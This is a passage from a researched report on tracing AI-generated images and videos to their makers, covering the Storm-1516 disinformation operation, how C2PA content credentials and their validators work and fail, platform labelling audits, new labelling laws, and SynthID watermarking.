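In at least half of the operations, the operators then laundered the story by getting a news outlet, usually in Africa or the Middle East, to publish an article repeating it. Their network cited the article instead of the original post. One false story about Germany's foreign minister appeared on a throwaway YouTube account on 29 July 2024, on a Nigerian news site the next day, and across the amplifying accounts from 31 July. Anyone looking up the claim would have found a Nigerian article about something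 that had supposedly happened in Nigeria. VIGINUM has high confidence that the operators paid these outlets. At least seven articles had labels such as "sponsored", and *The South African*, a news site, acknowledged receiving about €620 from an intermediary for one of them.

These tactics undermine the weaker evidence used to identify a creator. "Jules Vincent", supposedly a French-speaking freelance journalist, had an X account dating from 2018. It began posting about ecology on 15 November 2023, twelve days before releasing a video about a fictitious plan to bury toxic waste in Ukraine, and stopped posting in December. He would have seemed plausible to anyone who glanced at the account's age and interests. In at least two other operations, the forgers added the logos of Ukrainian Telegram channels to make the material appear to come from them.

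Account history linked three videos to each other, but not to a named person. The three YouTube accounts that released them, on 17, 23 and 27 September 2023, were all created on 30 September 2022. VIGINUM infers that the operators bought the accounts from one supplier.

Investigators have named people and organisations behind the operation with varying confidence:

- **The websites.** VIGINUM connects at least 293 sites, most of them imitating news outlets, to a network run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. It relies on patterns in how someone registered, configured and hosted the sites. Dougan had registered some early ones in his own name or under a known pseudonym. The agency treats his involvement as established.
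- **The think tank.** On 31 December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* states as fact that the centre directed and subsidised deepfakes, and built a server for AI tools, with money from the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The announcement offers no supporting evidence. Four months later VIGINUM reported close links between Dougan and the centre, but could not confirm that the centre was directly involved.
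- **Military intelligence.** A European intelligence service gave the *Washington Post* documents that name a GRU officer as the operation's paymaster and coordinator. VIGINUM found leaked data in which a man of that name gave the GRU's headquarters as his address. It still said that it could not confirm his role or his unit's.

Governments have also worded their conclusions differently. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) calls the group a Russian creation but says only that it is "reportedly linked" to people close to the government. In December 2025, Germany said it was now certain that Russia had tried to influence its federal election through Storm-1516 (Connor, 2025, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*). The Russian embassy called the accusations baseless and absurd. Germany's greater certainty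 came from its security agencies. According to StratPost's *Berlin Accuses Russia of Cyberattack, Election Meddling*, they had reliable information that GRU-backed organisations were behind the campaign, but outsiders cannot check that information.

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the data confirm funding by the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a link VIGINUM had been unable to confirm. Hackers can alter files before releasing them, so the finding depends partly on checks by CORRECTIV and The Insider, the two news outlets that examined the data. But it agrees with what the US Treasury had said nearly two years earlier.

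All of this concerns who runs and pays for the operation. For most individual videos, the public still doesn't know who wrote the script or operated the AI tool, and VIGINUM describes the division of labour as uncertain. Exposure has not stopped the operators. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a campaign still under way in September 2026.

### Why published cases make this look easier than it is

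In all three cases, public evidence gave only part of the answer, and the rest came from people who talked or from non-public records. AbKa and the magician spoke to reporters. Even in the Russian case, the X user who first posted a video about Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States admitted taking $100 for it. He named the man who had paid him, a pro-Russian activist living in Russia's consulate in Sydney. Much of the other evidence came from phone companies, subpoenaed emails and a hack.

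Researchers who study cyberattacks have a similar problem. *Wave your false flags!* (2016), a paper on deception by hackers, lists "mistakes, overlaps, and luck" among the things attribution relies on. But VIGINUM notes that since January 2024 the people running Dougan's network have stopped making the errors that public reports had described, and have increasingly used a service that hides where a site is hosted.

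The cases also received unusual attention. NPR reported that the Rafah picture was the most widely shared AI image ever, the robocall interfered with an election, and several governments investigated Storm-1516. A fake that embarrasses a local councillor will not be investigated with subpoenas or by foreign intelligence services.

Selection makes the published record look better still, because a reporter who fails to find the creator usually has no story. Suppose that investigators identify the creator in a share *r* of cases, and that they publish a fraction *a* of their successes and a fraction *b* of their failures. The success rate among published cases is then

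*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

If investigators succeed 10% of the time and publish 90% of their successes but only 10% of their failures, half of the published cases will be successes. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real ones. The survey of fact-checks discussed earlier found the same bias in reverse image searches, where failures are rarely published. VIGINUM's 77 operations are also a selected group, since they include only those it could tie to Storm-1516. A video that the operators released without any of their usual accounts, sites or methods would probably be missing.

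### Naming the wrong person

In the robocall case, recipients had good reason to blame the former party chair, who was a victim. The caller ID showed the former chair's number, and the end of the message told recipients to call the same number to opt out.

A real person's likeness can also mislead someone tracing a video to its maker. In October 2024 the people behind Storm-1516 released a video in which a man accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, of assaulting him when he was a pupil. The X account that posted it used the name of a real former pupil of the school. News organisations concluded that someone had probably generated the video from his likeness, and VIGINUM thinks the operators may have taken photographs from his social media accounts. A viewer who matched the face, name and school would have identified the former pupil correctly but wrongly blamed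 him for the false accusation.

Performers are a harder case because they did take part. Fact-checkers identified a woman who posed as an employee of Cartier's New York shop in a video about Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. She appears to have been a student who had lived in St Petersburg, where the operators probably recruited her. Calling her the creator would overstate her role and leave out the people who hired her.

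Fakers can also plant evidence that points to another country or group, or spread false claims about who is behind an operation. In March 2024, Storm-1516's operators spread a false story that the US State Department was secretly running Doppelgänger, a separate Russian influence operation.

*The attribution story of WhisperGate* (2025), a conference presentation about a cyberattack, notes that politicians need very high confidence before publicly blaming a group or government. Private individuals deserve at least as much caution, since a student or teacher lacks a government's means of publicly denying an accusation. Before publishing a name, an investigator should look for evidence that a faker could not have planted, and should ask the person for their account, as NPR did with AbKa and Shah. Without that evidence, it is safer to name only the account. The FCC withheld names even after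 establishing what had happened, and its public order calls the magician "Individual-1" and omits the party official's name and the phone number.

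## What a content credential records and what it proves

Investigators found the sender of the Biden robocall by asking one phone company after another where the call had come from. A content credential is an attempt to build that kind of chain in advance. Each camera or program that supports the system adds a signed entry, stored in a manifest, when it makes or changes a file. A file that has passed through several tools can carry several manifests. The C2PA (2026) specification sets out what goes into a manifest and how to check it. The rules described here come from version 2.3, dated January 2026. Version 2.4 followed in April.

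### The parts of a manifest

A manifest contains assertions, a claim and a signature.

An *assertion* is a single statement about the file. A camera might write one assertion giving its make and lens, another recording that it created the file, and another containing a thumbnail. The *hard binding* is the assertion that uses a cryptographic hash to tie the manifest to one particular file. Every manifest that describes new or changed content must have exactly one hard binding.

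The hash can't cover the whole file. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and nobody can in practice compute the hash of a file that already contains that hash. The signing software therefore skips some bytes, called the exclusion range, and notes where they are. If *F* is the file, *E* the exclusion range and *H* the hash function, the manifest stores

*h* = *H*(*F* without *E*).

A validator (any software that checks credentials) recomputes this value from the file it receives. Only changes to bytes outside *E* affect the result. Ideally *E* contains only the manifest, but the format also lets a signer include other data in *E*, such as ordinary metadata.

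*Ingredients* are the files used to make the current one. When an editing program opens a photograph, it writes an ingredient assertion that marks the photograph as the parent of the new file. A picture pasted into a collage is marked as a component. If an ingredient has its own manifests, the program should copy them into the new file so the history builds up, but it need not include the ingredient itself.

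The *claim* lists the assertions, with a hash of each one, and names the product that wrote the claim. It separates assertions into two lists, "created" and "gathered". The signer takes responsibility for created assertions but does not vouch for gathered ones, which come from elsewhere, such as details typed in by a user. Validators check both lists for tampering, so a caption typed in by a user can pass the same tests as the camera's own record.

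The signature covers only the claim, but it indirectly protects the assertions and the file. The claim contains a hash of every assertion, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the file.

### Certificates and the trust list

A *certificate* links a signing key to a name. A certificate authority, usually a company that checks applicants, signs it to confirm that the key belongs to a particular product or organisation. Since anyone can make a certificate with any name in it, a validator also needs a list of trusted authorities. C2PA maintains one, the C2PA Trust List, for authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software.

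A company that wants to sign with its own C2PA certificate must put its tools through C2PA's conformance programme, according to a guide from IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Users can also add authorities or individual signers to their own validators' trust lists, so two validators may give different results for the same file.

Certificates expire, and an issuer can revoke one early, for instance after its key is stolen. Without a timestamp, a manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires. To keep the manifest valid for longer, the signer can ask a timestamping authority, an independent service, to countersign the signature with the date. Validators then judge the certificate as of that date. Like a web archive's copy, a trusted timestamp also gives investigators the latest date on which the file could have been created.

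### How a validator checks a file

C2PA does not fix the order of the main checks, although some depend on others. A natural order is:

1. **Find the manifests.** The validator looks inside the file, and then at any web address that the file or server supplies. The last manifest in the set is the active one, which describes the file as it now stands.
2. **Read the claim.** There must be exactly one, with all the required fields.
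3. **Check the timestamp**, because it determines the date on which to judge the certificate.
4. **Check the certificate** by following the chain of authorities up to one on a trust list.
5. **Check the signature** with the public key in the certificate.
6. **Check for revocation.** The file may include a saved response from the issuer about the certificate's status. If it doesn't, the validator may ask the issuer online, but it doesn't have to.
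7. **Check the assertions** by comparing each one with its hash in the claim.
8. **Check the ingredients** by repeating most of these steps for every earlier manifest.
9. **Check the content** by recomputing the file's hash and comparing it with the hard binding.

The specification grades manifests as Well-Formed, Valid or Trusted. A Well-Formed manifest follows the format. A Valid one also has an intact signature, made while the certificate was in force. A Trusted one is Valid and has a certificate that leads to an authority on a trust list. These grades don't quite fit the validation steps. Read literally, the certificate check requires the validator to reject any claim whose certificate doesn't lead to a listed authority, so no manifest could be Valid but not Trusted. Two careful programmers could therefore write validators that report a file with such a certificate differently.

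### One photograph, two signatures and a changed byte

Suppose a camera signs a photograph of a mayor opening a bridge. Someone then uses AI editing software to replace the mayor's face with another politician's, and the software signs the result. Later, one byte of the edited picture changes.

| Stage | What a validator reports | Attribution targets identified |
|---|---|---|
| The camera signs the photograph | One Trusted manifest; the file matches its hash | Tool: the camera |
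| The AI editor replaces the face and signs | Two Trusted manifests; the file matches the newer hash | Tool: the AI editor. Original: the camera's photograph |
| One byte of the picture changes | The hash does not match, so the validator rejects the active manifest | None |

At the first stage the camera's manifest identifies the device, and nothing in it needs to name the photographer.

At the second stage, the editor validates the camera's manifest and records the outcome in its ingredient assertion. It then records that it opened and edited the photograph, hashes the new picture, and signs. A viewer can't assume that the list of edits is complete, since version 2.3 of the specification only recommends that tools declare whether it is.

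Anyone who checks the edited file can verify both signatures but only the editor's hash. The validator cannot recompute the camera's hash because the file no longer contains the original photograph, so it relies on the editor's report that the photograph matched when the editor opened it. A dishonest editor could take a genuine camera manifest from an unrelated photograph and list it as the ingredient.

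The record identifies the original but does not include it. An investigator who finds a candidate through a reverse image search can use the camera's hash, which remains in the file, to test whether the candidate is exactly the file that the camera signed. A match is stronger evidence than comparing the pictures by eye, but the test works only with an exact copy, not one that a website has resaved.

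At the third stage, the signatures still verify because the claims have not changed, and only the comparison between file and hash fails. The validator can't determine whether someone altered the picture or attached the wrong manifest, and a single hash over the whole file doesn't show which byte changed or whether the change matters. For video, signers can hash the content in blocks, which lets the validator locate the part that failed. C2PA advises against showing viewers the information in a manifest that fails this check. Software that shows it anyway must add a warning and must not attribute the information to the signer, so the file is left unattributed.

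The effect of changing a byte after signing depends on where the byte is. If it is in an assertion, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If it is in the claim, the signature check fails. If it is in metadata that the signer placed in the exclusion range, every check can still succeed.

### Adding a person or a publisher

By design, the credential in this example names two products but not the people who used them. In version 2.0, published in January 2024, C2PA stopped using the word "actor" for people and organisations in its trust model and focused on hardware and software.

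A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), has defined an extension for identity. Its *Identity Assertion* specification describes how a person or organisation can prove control of a digital identity and attach it to a file made by them or on their behalf. The tool still signs the manifest, and the person or publisher signs the identity assertion inside it with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, and validators that comply with CAWG's rules must support that list.

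The identity assertion extension suits broadcasters better than individuals. IPTC says a certificate for signing the assertions costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and in July 2026 it knew of only one commercial signing product with built-in support for the method it recommends. If Zila AbKa had signed her Rafah picture with an identity assertion and a trusted timestamp in February 2024, she would have had dated evidence that she held the file then, but not proof that she typed the prompt. Signing is also voluntary, and someone who makes a fake to deceive people has no reason to do it.

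A publisher's signature can show that the publisher had a file by a certain date, but not that it was the first to post it. To protect sources, IPTC advises newsrooms to remove all existing manifests before publication and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for, a practice it calls "clean slate stamping". A file published this way identifies the news organisation but no longer contains the camera's record.

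### How a valid credential can mislead

A valid credential can still contain a false record. Under C2PA's guiding principles, validation checks only whether provenance data is well formed, untampered and tied to the file, not whether it is good or bad.

An attacker can exploit this by getting an untampered device to sign a scene it did not capture. The simplest method is to point a camera at a screen. The credential then correctly records that the camera took a photograph, but viewers may take it to mean that the scene was real.

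An attacker who steals a signing key can write any assertions she likes, as in the forged camera record described earlier. Validators will report the file as Trusted until the issuer learns of the theft and revokes the certificate, and those that don't check for revocation will keep doing so afterward. A certificate authority could cause the same problem by issuing a certificate to a product that signs whatever its users give it. A certificate that the attacker makes herself is much less dangerous because it doesn't chain to a certificate on a trust list.

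A forger can re-sign a picture without a stolen key by stripping the AI generator's manifest, opening the picture in an ordinary editor that supports credentials, and saving it. The new manifest accurately records that the editor opened a file of unknown origin. A careful validator will note that the ingredient has no manifest, but a viewer who sees only a credential signed by a well-known editing program may well assume that the program verified where the picture came from.

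### The Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III the first Nikon product to support its authenticity service, intended mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign pictures it should not have signed.

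The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The camera accepted a raw file from another Z6III without credentials enabled and signed the combined result. Adam Horshack, who found the problem, first used a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes his next, more worrying test, in which he generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format, and inserted the data into a raw file from his second camera. The first camera signed it, and the picture passed validation. Because it was an exact digital copy of the generated image, it would have none of the glare or screen pattern that can give away a photograph of a monitor.

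The credential correctly identified the camera that signed the file, but wrongly attributed the picture to that camera. Horshack only had to get the camera to treat outside data as its own, without breaking any cryptography or stealing a key.

Nikon suspended the service without giving a reason, according to RedShark News. PetaPixel points out that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates and did not affect those already on cameras. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025.

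Nikon could revoke its certificates, but it couldn't make other companies' software act on the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues later ran a signed AI image from a Z6III through two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's validator reported that the signature was valid, while Verifieddit reported that it was invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

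Under C2PA's rules, a validator may accept a signature even after the certificate is revoked if the file has a trusted timestamp and a saved response from the issuer showing that the certificate was good when the camera signed. This protects photographers who used their cameras honestly before the revocation, but also protects forgeries made before anyone discovered the flaw.

### Objections to the specification

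Golaszewski and colleagues, mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, raise problems well beyond the Nikon case. Their April 2026 paper summarises a longer security analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. They read the specification as making only two security guarantees, that validators can detect tampering with the manifest and with the file outside the exclusion range. They argue that it fails to provide either, and that nobody should yet rely on credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The specification and its supporters' guidance contain answers to most of these objections, though some are better than others.

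**Revocation.** Golaszewski and colleagues' most serious criticism is that validators do not have to check online whether a certificate has been revoked, so an attacker can keep using a stolen key. C2PA made the online check optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. It prefers the signer to save the certificate issuer's response when signing. But that response cannot reveal a theft discovered later, and a thief can save one too. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have validators download complete lists of revoked certificates, which would not reveal which certificate the user was checking. C2PA bars signing software from using such lists, mainly because they can be large and slow to download. Their criticism of optional checks seems right, since the Nikon forgeries kept passing validation in practice.

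The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The researchers did this with a test picture, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning. IPTC says recent versions have dealt with early weaknesses, for example by requiring secure timestamps, but this requirement doesn't prevent someone from replacing a timestamp. Since C2PA version 2.2, signers can also include their claimed signing time in the signed data. A large gap between the two dates would then be visible, but validators don't have to check for one.

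Replacing a file's timestamp may do limited harm when dating the file. An honest timestamping authority gives only the current time, so the replacement should carry a later date than the original. The file did exist by that later date, so the replacement still gives a correct but looser upper bound on when the file was created. An investigator would be wrong to treat the timestamp as the creation date.

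A failed check on an old file may mean only that its certificate has expired. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A trusted timestamp lets a manifest stay valid after its certificate expires. IPTC describes timestamps as a requirement, but version 2.3 of the standard only recommends them.

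**Unprotected data.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts location data in the exclusion range. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA holds that the signer vouches only for its created assertions, so the signer is not responsible for ordinary metadata even when the hash covers it. A camera can vouch for a location by putting it in a signed assertion. Validators should also report when a signer has excluded more than the manifest. C2PA's account of the rules is fair, but few people looking at a map beside a "valid" result would know them.

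The exclusion range exists because a photographer may need to remove a location later for her own safety. C2PA also lets a later signer blank out an assertion and declare having done so, though IPTC says few tools handle this well. The researchers propose using additional signatures instead.

The same picture can pass one conforming validator and fail another, as the Nikon image did. The researchers blame loose rules, missing information such as version numbers, and a certification process that relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine source code. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes credentials, says the conformance programme ensures implementations behave consistently. IPTC says products must meet security requirements for both producing and checking credentials, but Golaszewski and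 colleagues say the programme sets no such requirements for validators.

Version 2.3 of the specification lets signers and validators state which version they used, and validators can also state which trust list they used. That should make disagreements easier to explain, although the signer's version field is optional and validators can ignore it. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

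C2PA (2025) says it chose established technologies because they were "battle-tested". The researchers agree about the cryptography and use the same phrase, but they argue that C2PA has combined the technologies badly. Their four published demonstrations show that a validator can be wrong about the date, the location, or whether to trust the signer, though none changes a picture's protected pixels without breaking the hash. For attribution, an error about the signer is the most damaging, because the signer's identity is the evidence of which tool made the picture.

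## How often content credentials reach the viewer

Even a perfectly reliable credential helps only if it reaches the viewer. A camera, editor or AI generator first has to sign the file. The manifest then has to reach the platform undamaged, and the platform has to read it and show the viewer something as a result.

The losses multiply. If *s* is the share of files that get a signature, *a* the share of those that arrive undamaged, *r* the share of those that the platform reads, and *d* the share of those for which it shows a label, then the share of all files with a label is

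*s* × *a* × *r* × *d*.

If each stage worked 80% of the time, viewers would see a label on only 41% of files.

An investigator needs more than a label, which is only a short notice beside a post, such as "AI info". She wants the manifest itself, which identifies the signer and may list earlier files. If *k* is the share of undamaged manifests that the platform leaves in the copy people can download, she can examine

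*s* × *a* × *k*

of all files. A platform can do well on the first measure and score zero on the second, because its software can read a manifest as the file arrives, add a label, and then publish a copy without the manifest.

### Which files get a signature

AI generators attach credentials most consistently. OpenAI has added them to its images since February 2024 and Google's Gemini since August 2025. More services joined in 2026, including Grok Imagine in April, Kling in November and HeyGen in December. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to pictures and videos made on meta.ai, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta's Muse agent began attaching them in November. People who run a model on their own computer do not have to attach credentials.

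Photographers who use dedicated cameras mostly have to choose content credentials and pay for them themselves. According to Sony's December 2026 product page, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, owners must buy a $24.99 annual licence before the camera will sign anything, and the service covers only still images. Canon's equivalent also requires paid activation. It works on two models, the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and was due to start in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, according to the photography site PhotoWorkout.

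Phones matter more because so many people take pictures with them. Google's Pixel 10 signs photographs at capture. Samsung's Galaxy S25 initially attached a credential only if the user had edited the photograph with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from June 2025, called this backward, since credentials were originally meant to prove that a photograph was real. Apple was engaging with content authenticity efforts by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

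PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer why progress on content credentials was so slow. Camera makers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, and publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. Even if a manifest arrives intact, software that relies on the C2PA Trust List may not recognise the camera's signature, because no dedicated camera had passed C2PA's conformance programme by mid-2026.

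The best public count of credentials on websites comes from IPTC's Metawatch project, which fetches images and checks each one for a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one on 1 July 2026. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.36%, but this was not a random sample of the internet. The sites on which Metawatch found credentials were mostly news outlets, in countries from Kyrgyzstan to Chad. The figure therefore describes pictures on that kind of website after the publisher's software has processed them. It doesn't cover social media or messaging apps, and it doesn't show whether a picture without a manifest was never signed or had its manifest deleted.

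Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, so none of the listed signers was a camera maker. Thirteen images passed validation. One failed because its certificate had expired and another because its data had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when the servers that deliver a site's pictures recompress them. Metawatch had found only four credentials in its run of 19 May, but it checked fewer images then, and the numbers are too small to show a trend.

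About two images in every thousand carry credentials, so a missing credential is almost no evidence that an image is synthetic. If people now distrusted every picture without one, as PetaPixel hoped they eventually would, they would reject nearly every genuine photograph in IPTC's sample.

### What happens to the manifest on upload

In a 2025 test, none of eight social media platforms preserved the manifest of an uploaded video with content credentials. A September 2026 study found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube commonly stripped AI provenance signals after upload.

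A third test seems more encouraging, but it measured an easier step, whether platforms accept signed files. A platform can accept a signed file and still publish it without the manifest. In June 2026, three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically, while the others had file-transfer limits, moderation steps or older publishing systems that strip metadata. The figure comes from an adoption study by AI Identifiers, as summarised on the consultancy Rubinlake's page *Digital Provenance*.

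Most platforms recompress every upload, partly to save bandwidth, which creates a new file without the original metadata unless the software copies it across. Even if the software copied the manifest unchanged, the hash in it would no longer match the file. *Getting to the source*, from Magnet Forensics, a company that makes tools for digital investigators, calls it a misconception that platforms deliberately pick out and delete particular metadata values.

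The US think tank RAND argues that content credentials have a basic weakness. They work only if every link from camera to screen follows the standard, which RAND considers unrealistic in an open system where most platforms recompress everything. This account of RAND's *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* comes from *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide by the influencer-marketing company Make Influence, which dates the RAND publication to June 2026.

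RAND describes the current situation correctly, but recompression need not destroy the credentials. A platform could validate the uploaded file, recompress it, and sign the new version with the upload listed as an ingredient, as an editing program does. The provenance chain would survive, although the viewer would have to trust the platform's report that the original passed validation. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that technology companies have the talent to implement the standard and need only the will.

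Privacy is a respectable reason for platforms to be reluctant to keep credentials. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by a software developer, says that stripping metadata is arguably a good default on social media because it protects users' privacy, although professional publishers probably want to keep credentials. Masnick, writing on the blog Techdirt in August 2026, describes a scenario from a report by WITNESS in which a documentary maker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed her production software, which supports credentials, so the marking system could reveal who she is although she never used AI. Removing personal details while keeping the record of which tools handled a file would meet much of this objection, but as noted earlier, few tools handle such removals well.

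A platform's label doesn't carry over when someone downloads a picture and uploads it again. Suppose the AI editor had signed the picture of the flooded high street. The platform might have labelled the post from the account with forty followers, but the large account downloaded the picture and uploaded it again, and that second file would have had no manifest. Unless the platform also checked for a watermark or recognised the picture, the copy that most people saw would have had no label.

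Make Influence advises anyone who may need to prove that a picture is genuine to keep the original file, with its manifest, somewhere other than the platform. An investigator should therefore ask whoever posted a picture for the original file, even if the post has no label. Photographers can also upload a signed picture to Sony's Camera Verify service and get a web link to a report on how the camera captured it. The link sits in the text of a post, so recompression doesn't affect it. But someone who reposts the picture can leave the link out or paste it beside a different picture, so a viewer has to compare the picture with the report.

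### What platforms read and what they show

Indicator has run two audits of whether platforms label AI-generated material. In the first, published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

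For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. IPTC then worked out from the results which kinds of metadata each platform seemed to be reading:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, nothing from Meta |
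| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's files, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's files |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's files |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's files |

Much of the trouble comes from recording the same fact in two ways. IPTC's standard vocabulary, Digital Source Type, states how a picture was made, including whether AI generated it. OpenAI and Google put this statement in a signed manifest, while Meta AI put it in ordinary metadata. LinkedIn seemed to read only manifests, and Instagram only ordinary metadata, so LinkedIn missed Meta's pictures and Instagram missed everyone else's. Pinterest checked both places, but its software could not interpret Google's manifest, which was more complex than OpenAI's and followed a different version of the C2PA specification.

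This helps explain the two scores of 67%, because a platform that recognises files from two of the three companies will score about two-thirds if each company supplied a similar number. A software change could close this gap, and IPTC suggests that every generator write the statement in both places. If the files were split evenly, about 35 of Instagram's 105 would have come from Meta's generator. Instagram would then have labelled fewer than half of the pictures made by its parent company's generator, which a mismatch between standards does not explain.

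Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used for the upload. Viewers can't see this, and a missing label may mean only that the poster used a different device.

Viewers also cannot tell from an Instagram label whether it is based on a valid signature or on ordinary metadata, which is weaker evidence because anyone can edit it.

Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Outside auditors can't distinguish this from a failure to read the data, because the post is unlabelled in both cases.

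These audits probably overstate how often people see a label on a typical synthetic picture. The March test files came from three large companies that had promised to mark their output, and Indicator uploaded them directly. A picture that had already passed through a messaging app, or that came from a generator with no marking, would be labelled less often. The September 2026 study mentioned above probably overstates labelling too. The four platforms labelled 61% of its files, but all the files carried standard AI provenance signals, so the figure isn't comparable with Indicator's.

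Even when an "AI-generated" label is correct, an investigator cannot use it to identify the tool, the original, the first publisher or the creator. The manifest that triggered the label would usually have identified the tool, but the platform discards it.

Viewers can install a browser extension that looks for manifests instead of relying on the platform to display them, but the extension can find only those that websites have kept. PetaPixel tested Digimarc's extension for two weeks and found it mostly useless because almost no photographs online had credentials.

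### How much progress there has been

The industry's own account is much more positive. The Content Authenticity Initiative reports that it has more than 6,000 members, and argues that credentials stopped being theoretical in 2025. It cites the Pixel 10, which put them in the hands of millions of people, and Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera that supports them. C2PA announced that TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. The UK government is trialling credentials on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026).

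Some of this progress shows up in independent tests. Between Indicator's two audits, Google began applying credentials more consistently, and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the test files. The value of *s* has clearly risen for AI-generated pictures because so many generators now sign their output.

The number of members doesn't show how many files carry credentials. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, but that total combines credentials, hidden watermarks and labels that users added themselves. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of AI videos that TikTok missed. None of the evidence of progress concerns *k*, the share of manifests that survive for someone else to check.

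### What the law now requires

The EU's marking duty, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, a date Constantin (2026) reported shortly beforehand in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older systems until 2 December. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act sets no thresholds for these qualities. Companies that ignore Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

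The December deadline has passed. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), published in Poland on the day of the deadline, reports that the marking duty covers text, images, sound and video, and that a ban on intimate deepfakes took effect the same day. The counts and audits described here all predate the deadline, so they can't show whether it changed anything.

Article 50(2) requires the companies that make generators to mark their output, but it does not require platforms to keep or display the marks. The EU rule should therefore raise the share of files with a signature, though whether viewers see the credentials will still depend largely on the platforms.

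Since August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer the public a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms will have to check for provenance data in widely used standard formats, let users see it, and not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will also have to embed provenance data by default where technically feasible.

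David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, told Indicator that its second audit showed nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. Harris has an interest in that conclusion, but the audits support it. The duty not to strip provenance data matters most for attribution because it is the only one of these rules aimed directly at *k*. Its effect will depend partly on the word "knowingly", since a platform might argue that it loses manifests only as a side effect of recompression.

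## What a model watermark can say about a file's origin

A watermark in the pixels can survive when a platform strips a picture's manifest, but it holds a short string of bits, far less information than the manifest. Public detectors usually report only whether the watermark is present.

The main example is SynthID-Image, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023 and now uses to mark all of Google's AI-generated pictures. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain how it works and why they built it that way.

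### Embedding and reading a mark

SynthID-Image uses machine learning to train an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished picture and a payload, and returns a picture that looks the same but has slightly different pixel values. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score indicating whether a mark is present, along with its best estimate of each bit of the payload. It doesn't need the unmarked picture or the prompt.

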